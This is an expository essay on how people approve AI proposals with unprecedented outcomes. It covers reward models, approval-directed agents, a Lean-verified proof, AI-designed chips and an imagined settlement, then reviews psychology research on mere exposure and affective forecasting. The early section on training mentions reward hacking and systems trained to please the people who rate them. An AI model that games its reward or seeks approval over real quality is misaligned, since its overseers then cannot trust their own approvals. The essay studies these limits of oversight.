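# Human approval of AI proposals whose outcomes nobody has experienced

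## What approval of an unprecedented proposal requires

Human approval is one of the main safeguards on artificial intelligence. People rate what AI systems produce, and developers train the systems on those ratings. When a trained system later puts forward a plan, design or policy, a person often has to approve it before anyone carries it out. In this section, a proposal is anything the system puts forward, and the evaluator is the person or group who must approve it. The safeguard is easiest to trust when the evaluator is familiar with that kind of proposal. But AI systems now also produce things without close precedent, so the evaluator may have to approve or reject an outcome that nobody has experienced. The value of that decision depends on what the evaluator would need to know to make it well.

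### How approval enters training and use

The usual way to train a system on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two or more outputs written for the same request and choose the best one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs people chose. They adjust the original system over many rounds of trial and error until its outputs score well with the reward model. The reward model scores these outputs in place of human raters, so no person looks at most of them.

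Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how choices relate to preferences. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of the whole approach, set out the most common one. The chance that a person picks an option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). Here U is the worth of what follows from the option, E averages that worth over the possible outcomes according to their probability, and β measures how consistently people pick the better option. For two outputs A and B this gives:

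P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(E[U(A)] − E[U(B)])))

If β is 1 and A is better by one unit, people choose A about 73% of the time; if A is better by three units, they choose it about 95% of the time. If β is 0, they choose at random. Training the reward model reverses this calculation, using how often people chose A to infer how much better A seemed to them.

Once an AI system is in use, each approval is a decision about one action, such as when an agent asks its user before moving money or an engineer signs off on a drawing the system produced. Training has already shaped the system to please people much like the evaluator, so a proposal's appeal is weaker evidence of its quality than if the source had not been trained to appeal to people. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training but fails to do what its designers wanted.

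Raters and signatories alike usually judge before the consequences arrive. They give foresight approval, which rests on their own expectation of the outcome.

### Prediction and valuation

That expectation has two parts. A prediction is a judgement of what will happen if people carry out the proposal. A valuation is a judgement of how good that would be for those affected. The E[U] in the formula above combines them:

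E[U(a)] = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if people take action a, which is the prediction, and U(o) is the valuation.

*Approval directed agents*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about systems that take whatever action their overseer would rate highest, gives an example of what goes wrong when one part is missing. An AI system is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that its overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system drives onto the bridge. Its forecast is sound, but the ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. If the overseer had rated a safe crossing 0, a detour −1 and a collapse −1,000, crossing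 would have had an expected rating of −10, and the system would have taken the detour.

Ordinary ratings also fail to separate the two parts. A rater who marks down a plan for a car-free district may expect traffic jams in the neighbouring streets, or may just dislike walking. The reward model learns the same lower score in either case. But a traffic study could correct the forecast, while a dislike of walking might change only after months of living in such a district, or not at all.

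It is important to distinguish predicting an outcome from judging whether it would be good to live with. Evaluators can get most of what they need for a prediction from physics, statistics, test results, and the record of similar projects. Someone who has never eaten a certain mushroom can establish that it is poisonous, but it is harder to establish second-hand whether it tastes good. The difference in difficulty is even greater when judging a whole way of living.

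Predictions and valuations need to be distinguished carefully when the outcome consists largely of people's reactions. "Two-thirds of the residents will choose to stay after three years" is a prediction, even though it concerns what people like. Judging how good those years were for them is a valuation. An evaluator could predict the figure correctly and still misjudge how good the years were, since people stay for many reasons, including having nowhere else to go.

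### What an evaluator has to go on

Forecasters use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to be a guide to it. For valuation, we can define an experiential reference class as the past experiences, one's own or reported by others, that are similar enough to a proposed outcome to inform a judgement of it. For example, a person thinking of moving to a colder city can draw on remembered winters and on what friends there say about theirs.

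No rule settles which similarities make a past experience "similar enough." Those remembered winters may match the new city in temperature but differ in that the person had family nearby. An evaluator therefore does better to assess a proposal feature by feature. The class may contain many cases for one feature and none for another, and the feature with none may be the one that decides whether the outcome is good.

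Outcomes can be new in different degrees:

- **New to this evaluator.** Others have lived with the outcome and can describe it, as parents can to someone without children. The class holds reports, if no memories.
- **New to everyone.** People can describe the outcome, but neither the evaluator nor anyone the evaluator could ask has experienced it. This is an unprecedented outcome. A way of life whose last members died without leaving an account is, for practical purposes, in the same position.
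- **Not yet conceived.** The possibility has not occurred to anyone. A written proposal brings its main outcome into view by describing it, but side effects that nobody has thought of stay out of the evaluator's prediction and valuation alike.

### A proof, a chip and a settlement

A lack of comparable past cases matters least when the proposal is a mathematical proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI system, Claude. Yates (2026) explains the hypothesis in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* as the claim that the prime numbers never stray too far from the pattern expected of them on average. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. No human has read it through, as McBurnett (2026) points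 out in *After the heroes*, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do so because the proof is formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program, the kernel, can do that checking however long the proof is. People then have to trust the kernel, but they reduce how much they rely on it by running several checkers that different programmers wrote separately, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof was developed. That checker comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that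 it cannot accept a false result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a further check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

The only judgement left to people was whether the formal statement at the head of the code matched what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how the two can differ. A line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more) is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent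 tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

An evaluator who accepts a proof predicts that nobody will find a gap in it or a counterexample to the theorem. Checking the proof settles this without anyone needing experience of anything resembling the theorem.

Mathematicians disagree about what the proof is worth, though their disagreement does not reopen the question of its correctness. Yates notes that hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply in effect that mathematicians want ideas they can grasp and pass on, which this proof has not given them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls that acceptance basically an appeal to authority.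 Rubinstein has begun a human-readable guide, but its 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Experience therefore plays some part even here, in what it is like for a field to have a theorem it cannot yet explain, a feeling Yates compares to waking up and finding that a familiar mountain has gone from the window.

Engineering parts with unfamiliar shapes are a little harder to evaluate. Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links, and specialists long designed them by hand. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to design them. Its method starts from the required performance and works backwards to a circuit, whereas engineers normally start from circuits they know and adjust them to meet the requirement (Princeton University, 2025). Toohey (2026) reports that the layouts look like QR codes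 and that the chips outperform human-designed ones. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta told The Engineer, a trade magazine.

An engineer who cannot say why such a chip works can still measure what it does on a bench, but only under the conditions tested. A chip that performs well on the first day at room temperature might fail in heat or after five years. With a conventional layout, the engineer would know from past failures where to look, so inexperience with the new layout makes its performance harder to predict. Judging the value of the outcome presents almost no difficulty, because the layout affects people through whether their phones hold a signal, and they have ample experience of that.

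The hard case is a form of communal life designed by an AI, and it has to be imagined. Suppose a system plans a settlement of three hundred people with no permanent households. Every few months it regroups the residents based on what it has learned about how they get along, and each group shares money, cooking and childcare. Planners could forecast the food bill and the hours of housework fairly well from existing households, but they would have much less evidence for predicting how people would treat one another when every arrangement is temporary.

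Valuing the result is even harder. People who have lived in monasteries, kibbutzim or student houses can report on shared meals and money, but nobody has raised a child in a group that a machine reshuffles three or four times a year, which is the feature that makes the proposal new. Without a close simulation, someone has to live in such a group to find out what it is like.

An evaluator can still use general knowledge about loneliness, coercion or illness to rule out many designs, and does not need to have lived in a settlement where a third of the children die to reject one. Experience is most needed to judge the remaining designs, where it is unclear whether an unfamiliar life would be a good one.

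### When approval counts as reliable

Approval is reliable, as the term is used here, if it tends to match what informed people would conclude after living with the outcome. That means spending years building on the proven theorem, using the chip, or living in the settlement. Informed people know the relevant facts, including how any alternatives that were tried turned out.

A high accuracy rate does not show that approval tracks what people would endorse afterwards. Suppose people would later endorse 90 of every 100 proposals from some system. An evaluator who approves everything will be right 90% of the time, but the approvals will give no information about any particular proposal. Two rates are more informative: the share of proposals worth endorsing that the evaluator approves, and the share of regrettable ones that the evaluator rejects. An evaluator who approves everything scores 100%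 on the first and zero on the second. People discover a wrong approval by living with the outcome, but they may never discover a wrong rejection, because the rejected proposal is not carried out.

Christiano's essay uses a related standard, the rating an overseer would give after considering an action at length, perhaps with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Longer thought can greatly improve a prediction, but without hindsight it adds nothing to the experiential reference class. A person could think about the reshuffled settlement for a year and still have no memory or report of living in one. This is why we tie reliability to living with the outcome, even though that test is much harder to carry out.

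The standard also has a problem, because living with an outcome may change the people who judge it. Christiano notes that even long reflection can have a milder version of this effect. Someone who thinks for a very long time may end up with different priorities, so he prefers to ask what the overseer would say after a few hours. Five years in the settlement could change people far more. Suppose the residents arrive caring a good deal about privacy, and after five years most of them no longer miss it and are glad they came. By the standard, whoever approved the plan was right. A critic could answer that the residents approve only because living there changed their judgement, and that people who had merely grown used to a deprivation would pass the same test. But rejecting every changed verdict would also discard whatever the residents learned, such as that privacy had mattered to them less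 than they supposed. Over the five years they both learned and changed, and an outsider may be unable to tell which produced the verdict.

The training methods described above do not address this problem. They treat preferences as static, as Tan and colleagues object, so a reward model reflects its raters' outlook when they gave their ratings. This seldom matters for the proof and the chip, since using a new chip doesn't change an engineer's idea of a good signal. For the settlement, the standard gives a clear answer if the residents would be glad of the move under both their old outlook and their new one, or would regret it under both. If the two outlooks disagree, the standard needs a further argument about which should count.

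## How novelty affects liking

In laboratory experiments, people like a stranger's face or a meaningless word more after seeing it a few times for two seconds each, even though nothing good or bad happens while they look at it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. It suggests that an evaluator's first rating of an unfamiliar proposal will tend to be lower than a later one. Whether the first rating is too low depends on why liking rises.

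### Liking after repeated exposure

In the standard demonstration, reported in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. Each person saw ten nonsense words for about two seconds at a time and said them aloud. Two words appeared once, two appeared twice, and the others appeared 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad each word's meaning was. They also rated two words they had never seen.

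Zajonc rotated the words so that each of the twelve was common for some participants and rare or absent for others. Every word got better ratings from people who had seen it at least five times than from people who had seen it at most twice. If repetition made no difference, the chance of this result for all twelve words would be (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 4,000.

Practice makes words easier to pronounce, which might have explained the result, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-looking characters that participants only had to look at. Eleven of the twelve were rated more favorably with repeated exposure, although Zajonc had heard that most were meaningless and very poor calligraphy. In a test with yearbook photographs of male students, repeated exposure made nine of twelve faces more likeable.

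Ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two adds about as much as going from ten to twenty. Further exposure therefore does little to increase people's liking for things they already know well. Other researchers found no effect when they tried the procedure with ordinary English words. Zajonc thought this unsurprising, since people have already seen those words thousands of times and ten more exposures add almost nothing.

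Participants rated items they had never seen between 2.56 and 2.79 on average, a little below the neutral point of 3, so they began with a mild dislike. People may also pay most attention to what they like least. Zajonc describes work by Albert Harrison, who measured how much one group explored various items and how much another group liked them. The correlation was −0.69 for nonsense words and −0.60 for faces. An evaluator who studies a strange proposal closely may just be checking it for danger.

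Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled two decades of experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking. Exposure would then account for roughly 7% of the variation in ratings. According to *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004), Bornstein found that the effect was larger when the items were complex, when showings were brief, when people saw several different items instead of one repeatedly, and when some time passed before they gave their rating.

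### Fear, uncertainty or ease

Zajonc's explanation was that animals and people slightly fear anything new, and that the fear wears off if nothing bad happens. He cites the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's description of a young raven that flies up to a perch when it meets a new object and stares at it for hours before beginning to approach. To look for a similar response in people, Zajonc showed participants nonsense words and measured jumps in their skin's electrical conductance, which are a sign of arousal. The jumps shrank each time a word was repeated and levelled off after seven or eight. A word that first appeared on the 67th of 86 trials still produced a full-sized jump, so participants had not simply grown tired of the session.

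A related account is based on uncertainty instead of fear. People find uncertainty unpleasant, so they come to like a thing as they get used to it and feel less uncertain. The main alternative explanation is processing fluency, which is how easily the mind takes something in. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose that the more easily people can process an object, the more they enjoy looking at it. Repetition makes processing easier, and people mistake that ease for a quality of the object.

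Some evidence for fluency comes from things people don't remember seeing. In a 1980 experiment that Szpunar and colleagues describe, William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular polygons for a thousandth of a second, five times each. Participants later preferred the polygons they had seen to new ones 60% of the time, but identified the familiar one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. In other work, shapes people had seen before looked brighter to them when they were asked about brightness, and darker when they were asked about darkness. It's hard to see how fading fear could do that, but people could mistake an unexplained feeling of ease for whichever quality they were asked about.

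*Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* tested the three explanations, which make different predictions about how a good or bad mood should influence the mere exposure effect. In four experiments, the researchers changed participants' moods before or after the exposures. The effect appeared every time, and mood made no difference to it. The results did not support any of the three explanations well.

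The explanations differ in whether they imply that an evaluator who gives a higher second rating has learned about the object. If the rating rose because the evaluator became less afraid, they have learned something, though perhaps only that the object is harmless. If it rose because practice made the object easier to look at, they may have learned nothing about it.

### When repetition becomes boring

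The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that liking follows an inverted U, in which people like moderately novel or complex things best and very strange or very familiar things less. In the two-factor version, which Berlyne and David Stang developed in the 1970s, repetition raises liking as people learn that the thing is safe, and lowers it as they get bored. Liking starts to fall when boredom outweighs the effect of learning that the thing is safe.

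The downturn in liking has not appeared consistently across experiments. In one of Zajonc's later experiments, liking for reproductions of artworks rose over the first five showings and then fell steadily. In others, people showed no sign of boredom after 80 showings.

In the early 1980s Wladyslaw Sluckin and colleagues tried to reconcile the two patterns by treating them as the rising and falling sides of one curve, an inverted U. Experiments with nonsense words mostly capture the rising side, because participants haven't had the chance to tire of the words. Experiments with things people already know well can capture the falling side. The group added that people control some of their own exposure. Parents stop choosing a first name once it seems too common, which keeps it from becoming tiresome, but they can't do that with surnames. The group therefore expected liking for surnames to follow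 the inverted U, and liking for first names mostly to keep rising with familiarity. In 2017 Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that, on average, liking rises with exposure and then falls. The fall appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard.

Szpunar and colleagues offer a possible reason for that exception. In their experiments, the shape of the curve depended on how people listened. In the most realistic experiment, 40 students heard 15-second excerpts of orchestral music, each played 2, 8 or 32 times. Half the students had to name the instrument playing the melody, so they listened closely. The other half heard the same music quietly in one ear while they followed a story in the other and pressed buttons at certain words.

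Among the close listeners, liking rose up to 8 hearings and then fell, returning by 32 hearings to its level for music they had never heard. Their average ratings ranged from 3.50 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. Among the students following the story, liking rose at every step up to 32 hearings. The downturn could easily go unnoticed in a study that mixed the two kinds of listener.

The results changed again with plain sequences of piano notes. Students who had to count the notes liked the sequences about the same after 64 hearings, with average ratings between 3.72 and 3.85, while students who heard them in the background came to like them more. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that listeners come to like real music more as they gradually learn its structure, and get bored when they have nothing left to learn. They acknowledge that the orchestral excerpts differed from the piano notes in many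 ways besides complexity, so this explanation is still partly a guess.

If it is right, liking rises partly because people learn in a way they could not have from the nonsense words. But the experiments also make it hard to treat a later rating as the true one. After 32 hearings, close listeners and distracted listeners rated the same music differently, and the close listeners had liked it more after 8 hearings than they did after 32. Someone who wants to correct a first impression by asking again has to decide when to ask and how closely people should have paid attention before then.

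### New designs and familiar ones

The industrial designer Raymond Loewy advised colleagues to aim for the "most advanced, yet acceptable" design. Paul Hekkert, Dirk Snelders and Piet van Wieringen tested this principle in a 2003 paper (summarized in Wozniak 2012). In three studies, people rated consumer products for how novel they were, how typical of their kind, and how attractive. Neither novelty nor typicality predicted attractiveness on its own, because novel products tend to be less typical and the two effects offset each other. When the researchers held typicality constant, people preferred more novel products, and when they held novelty constant, people preferred more typical ones.

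An unusual proposal may get lower ratings because it is hard to classify. This effect may be temporary, but ratings taken only once cannot show whether it is. *Dimensions in Appreciation of Car Interior Design* (Leder and Carbon, 2005) found that people generally preferred conventional car interiors to innovative ones. A companion paper, *The Repeated Evaluation Technique (RET)* (Carbon and Leder, 2005), tested whether this preference would last, using a procedure meant to imitate the effects of time and everyday exposure, and found that only the innovative interiors became more attractive.

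*Predicting Preferences for Innovative Design* (Carbon, 2015) explains the procedure. People rate a set of products for attractiveness, then rate each product on about 10 to 25 other qualities, and then rate attractiveness again. The middle stage forces them to think about each product from many angles. Carbon argues that this brings their judgements close to those they would reach only after weeks or months of dealing with the product, and that companies can use the procedure before launch to tell promising innovations from ones that will fail.

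The most useful test of the technique is *When the Others Matter* (Gerger, Leder and colleagues, 2011). In its first experiment, 27 students rated 18 realistic pictures of car interiors, half of them innovative and half conventional. In the middle stage, each student rated every picture on 25 scales, such as "elegant", "tacky" and "futuristic", for a total of 450 ratings. Liking for the innovative interiors overtook liking for the conventional ones, as it had in Carbon and Leder's study. In a second experiment, 54 other students went through the same stages, but each saw only innovative or only conventional interiors, and liking rose for both kinds.

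| How the students saw the interiors | Kind of interior | First rating (out of 7) | Rating after the middle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds together | Innovative | 2.90 | 3.75 |
| Both kinds together | Conventional | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| One kind only | Innovative | 3.26 | 3.77 |
| One kind only | Conventional | 2.96 | 3.60 |

Among students who saw only one kind of interior, the innovative ones scored only slightly higher for innovativeness than the conventional ones (3.58 versus 3.41). A third experiment, which showed eight interiors together, ruled out the longer session as the cause of the difference. So innovative interiors gained more from being studied only when people could compare them with ordinary ones.

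The questions asked in the middle stage also affect the ratings. In *Innovation is Appreciated When We Feel Safe*, Carbon, Faerber and colleagues (2013) had 51 students rate the same kind of pictures. In the middle stage, one group used flattering scales, with words such as "exciting", "ingenious" and "ground-breaking", while the other used worrying ones, with words such as "risky", "error-prone" and "inconvenient". Innovative interiors ended up rated above conventional ones only in the first group. In the second group, ratings rose slightly for all the interiors, and the conventional ones were still rated higher.

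When the students returned a week later, the innovative interiors had lost their gain in attractiveness. Another round of rating on the same scales brought the pattern back, though less clearly. The students also rated how much they would want to own each interior if they had to consider its price. The conventional interiors scored higher on this question throughout, and neither the scales nor the repetition detectably changed the answers.

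However, Carbon reports that people who scored high on a measure of rigidity, meaning that they held fixed opinions and habits, still preferred the less innovative product afterwards. Age made no difference. Carbon also makes the stronger claim that the technique separates successes from failures. Supporting that claim would require rating a set of designs this way before launch and then tracking how they did on the market, and the article gives no such figures.

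### What a second look reveals

A complex thing may hold more than people notice the first time, even if they have nothing to compare it to. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies of this, with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone went through a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low, including when the second time was less enjoyable than the first.

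O'Brien then asked whether the predictors had failed to foresee the pleasant ease of going through familiar material or the new things they would find in it. The evidence favoured the second explanation. The error depended on how complex the material was and, even when everyone had the same amount of exposure, on how much people discovered on the repeat. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the work, a person who imagines repeating an experience just replays the first one. In the last two studies, people paid to avoid a repeat that they would have enjoyed at least as much as the new alternative.

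An evaluator who has read a long proposal once may likewise feel that there is nothing more to find in it, which is a reason to read it again. But the evaluator may not like it more the second time, since what they missed may be a serious fault. O'Brien's participants were repeating things made to be enjoyed, so most of the details they had missed were probably pleasant.

### Were the first ratings wrong?

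The case for distrusting first ratings is that people like new things more after exposure, when they also know more about them. On this view, the later rating is better informed and the first was too low.

The second step is the problem. Zajonc's participants rated a nonsense word more highly after seeing it 25 times, although it had no meaning for them to learn. Ratings of badly drawn characters rose too. If liking rises for things with no merit to discover, a rise in liking isn't by itself evidence of merit.

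It may help to write a rating R as the sum of two parts:

R = m + f

Here m is how good the thing seems given what the evaluator knows about it, and f is the push that familiarity gives, whatever the thing is like. Between a first and a second rating the change is:

R₂ − R₁ = (m₂ − m₁) + (f₂ − f₁)

The first bracket is learning, and the second is habituation, which here means any change that comes from getting used to a thing and would also have happened with a worse thing. Anyone who looks at a single design can see only the total. The two parts may not be so separate in real minds. Carbon (2010) notes that long exposure changes both which objects people prefer and how they remember them, so the standard by which they judge m may shift too.

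A rating made before habituation can also be misleading. If familiarity raises ratings for reasons unrelated to merit, the first comparison between a new thing and an established rival will be biased towards the rival, because evaluators are already used to it. Suppose a new dashboard and an old one are equally good, but drivers' familiarity with the old one adds half a point to its rating. The old one will win the first comparison by half a point.

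The half point seems to be a real benefit. A driver who enjoys a dashboard more because it is familiar does enjoy it more, and the test of approval adopted earlier is what people conclude after living with a thing. But an alternative would also have become familiar if people had lived with it for as long. The benefit can therefore count in favour of keeping what people already have, at least until they adjust to a replacement, but it can't show that one new design is better than another.

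To separate learning from habituation, researchers would need good designs and poor ones, with quality established by something other than ratings. For dashboards this could be the number of mistakes drivers make over several months, and how long they take their eyes off the road. The good and poor designs should be equally complex and equally strange at first sight, and people should spend the same time with each. Habituation would then raise both by about the same amount. Learning should widen the gap between them. The quantity to measure is:

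(rise for the good designs) − (rise for the poor designs)

If good and poor designs both start at a rating of 3.0, and the good ones rise to 4.2 while the poor ones rise to 3.6, familiarity alone could explain the shared rise of 0.6. The extra 0.6 for the good designs is evidence of learning. If both reach 3.6, people have only got used to them. Ratings of the poor designs might also fall as people notice their faults.

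The car interior experiments don't quite make this comparison, because an innovative interior isn't necessarily a good one. Nobody had measured whether the innovative interiors were better to use, and the students had little chance to find out from pictures. The results look more like a change of viewpoint than knowledge. The gain depended on which adjectives the students had been considering, and it was gone in a week, whereas a driver who learns that a switch is easy to reach will usually still know it a week later.

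A second comparison would hold the amount of exposure constant and vary what people can learn from it. One group could look at pictures of a dashboard for an hour while another drives with it for an hour. If only the drivers' ratings move towards the measured quality, they have learned something from using the dashboard that they could not have learned from looking at it. O'Brien found that discovery mattered even with exposure held constant, which suggests that such an experiment could work.

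### From dashboards to policies

Zajonc limited the effect to exposure without reward or punishment, but living under a policy almost always brings one or the other. A family in the settlement with no permanent households would have its friendships strengthened or broken every few months, and those consequences would probably outweigh any effect of familiarity. We therefore can't use results on faces and tunes to predict how much people would come to like the place. The results only give us reason to expect that part of any early dislike would fade, even if the settlement were bad.

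The experiments apply more directly to what happens before approval, when an evaluator sees only text, drawings and presentations, which have no consequences of their own. Someone who has seen ten drafts of the settlement plan may like it more than they did at the first draft without knowing any more about what life there would be like. Planners who see support grow during a consultation should check whether people can now give better reasons for their view or have only become used to the idea. Planners can easily confuse the two when an AI system can produce any number of versions of its own proposal.

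The findings on comparison and wording may also apply to policies, though these studies did not test that. The innovative interiors came to be rated higher than the conventional ones when people rated both kinds together, but stayed lower when the questions between ratings were about risk. Whoever chooses the alternatives and writes the questions could influence an approval in the same way. "Risky" and "exciting" are both loose impressions when people are judging a picture of a dashboard, but questions about risk may be the most important ones to ask about a settlement, so an evaluator should not drop them just because new things gain less favour when they are asked.

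The timing of these effects is harder to apply to policies. A student can tire of an orchestral excerpt within a 40-minute session, while a policy might please people at first, bore or irritate them after a year, and then become so ordinary that they stop noticing it. The experiments don't show how many months of living under a policy correspond to 32 hearings. They suggest that surveys at three months and three years could give different results even if the policy hadn't changed, and that it wouldn't be obvious which to trust.

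## Predicting reactions to things one has never tried

An evaluator deciding on a settlement or a policy has to estimate how people will feel months or years after it begins, whereas students rating a car interior can look at a picture of it. Psychologists use the term "affective forecasting" for predicting one's own future feelings. They test it by asking people to predict their reaction to an event and then measuring their reaction when the event happens.

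An affective forecast is a prediction in the sense used earlier, since later feelings can prove it wrong. Evaluators also use it in their valuation, because people often judge how good an outcome would be by imagining how it would make them feel.

### The impact bias

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of this research, divide predictions of feelings into four parts in their review *Affective Forecasting* (2003): whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. The best-known error, called the impact bias, is expecting events to affect us more strongly and for longer than they do. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) list examples. Students overestimated how happy a desirable dormitory would make them and how unhappy an undesirable one would. People overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after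 a break-up, and academics overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure.

One cause of errors in predicting reactions is focalism, thinking about the event and forgetting what else will be going on. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how often they would think about the game. The error shrank, but did not disappear, when fans first considered what else would occupy them in the following days. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt.

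The bias makes good outcomes look better and bad outcomes look worse, so it doesn't consistently favour approval or rejection. An evaluator who dreads the settlement and one who longs for it may both overestimate how strongly it would affect them.

### A dispute over the question

Part of the error may come from how researchers ask about feelings. In most studies, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time after it. Later they report how happy they feel in general, and the researchers don't mention the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about the event and the second about their life as a whole.

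Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how happy they would feel just after an Obama victory. Half predicted their happiness in general, and half their happiness about the result. The question's wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and McCain's averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

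After the election, the accuracy of students' predictions depended heavily on how the happiness question was worded. Students asked about their happiness in general showed the usual bias. Obama's supporters were about half a standard deviation less happy than they had predicted, and McCain's were about 1.4 standard deviations happier. Among students asked how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier. Predicted and reported happiness correlated at 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the general one.

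In a second study, 99 students answered the general question about a future election and then chose the description that matched how they had understood it. Depending on the descriptions offered, 75% or 81% said they had taken it to be about the election. In a third study, on exam grades, students first answered how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made the general question clearer. Their predictions became more moderate. Predicted happiness fell from 8.44 to 7.38 for a better grade than expected and rose from 4.33 to 5.14 for a worse one.

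Levine and colleagues also pooled earlier studies and found much less overestimation when people answered specific questions on how they felt about an event, or answered immediately after it. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, and combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects. For specific questions, they recalculated the average error as 0.53 standard deviations instead of 0.37 when people answered after a delay, and 0.50 instead of roughly zero when they answered immediately.

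Part of this disagreement is about what counts as "at once". *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people predicted how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings straight after the article averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the prediction. Those who first answered a few questions about how well written the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. So people's feelings can fall well below their forecasts within minutes, even if the forecasts were fairly accurate for the moment of reading.

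Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They still disagree about how large that error is and how well people predict how they will feel when they think about the event. For approval of a proposal, the error about general happiness matters more when people would soon stop thinking about the outcome, as they might with a new tax form. Residents of the reshuffled settlement would be reminded of the arrangement at every meal, so their general mood could stay close to their feelings about it.

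But Levine's more encouraging results come from familiar kinds of event. Every student had received exam grades before, and most could remember an election. They could base their predictions on those experiences, and the studies give no reason to expect people without such experience to predict as accurately.

### Asking someone who has already tried it

The best-known way to improve an affective forecast is to ask a surrogate, someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates. Before meeting a male student, each woman saw either his photograph and a short profile, with details such as his age, home town and favourite film, or only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and then went on the date.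 According to Time, 33 women took part. The paper's abstract counts 25, probably because the others only supplied ratings for later women to use.

Women who had seen only a stranger's rating predicted their enjoyment more accurately than women who had seen the photograph and profile. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that a surrogate makes people 30 to 60 percent more likely to predict their experience accurately. This gain is relative, so if people were right 40% of the time without a surrogate, they would be right 52% to 64% of the time with one.

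Both the participants and independent judges wrongly expected information about the event to give a better forecast than a surrogate's report. According to the research team's report to the National Science Foundation, Korean participants also made too little use of surrogates, and people trusted friends' reports more than strangers', although the two were equally useful.

A little arithmetic shows when a surrogate should help. Suppose people's enjoyment of some event varies around a common average with standard deviation σ. A stranger's rating differs from that average, and so will the predictor's own reaction. The typical error from using the average rating of n strangers as the forecast is then:

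σ × √(1 + 1/n)

If σ is 10 points on a 100-point scale, predicting from one stranger's reaction gives a typical error of about 14 points, and predicting from ten strangers' reactions gives about 10.5. If people who read a description instead overestimate by 15 points on average, with a scatter of 10, their typical error is √(15² + 10²), or about 18, so even one stranger's reaction is a better guide. But if reactions vary twice as much (σ = 20), the error from using one stranger's reaction rises to 28, and the description is the better guide. The women in the speed-date experiment were students judging the same man, so their reactions may have been unusually alike.

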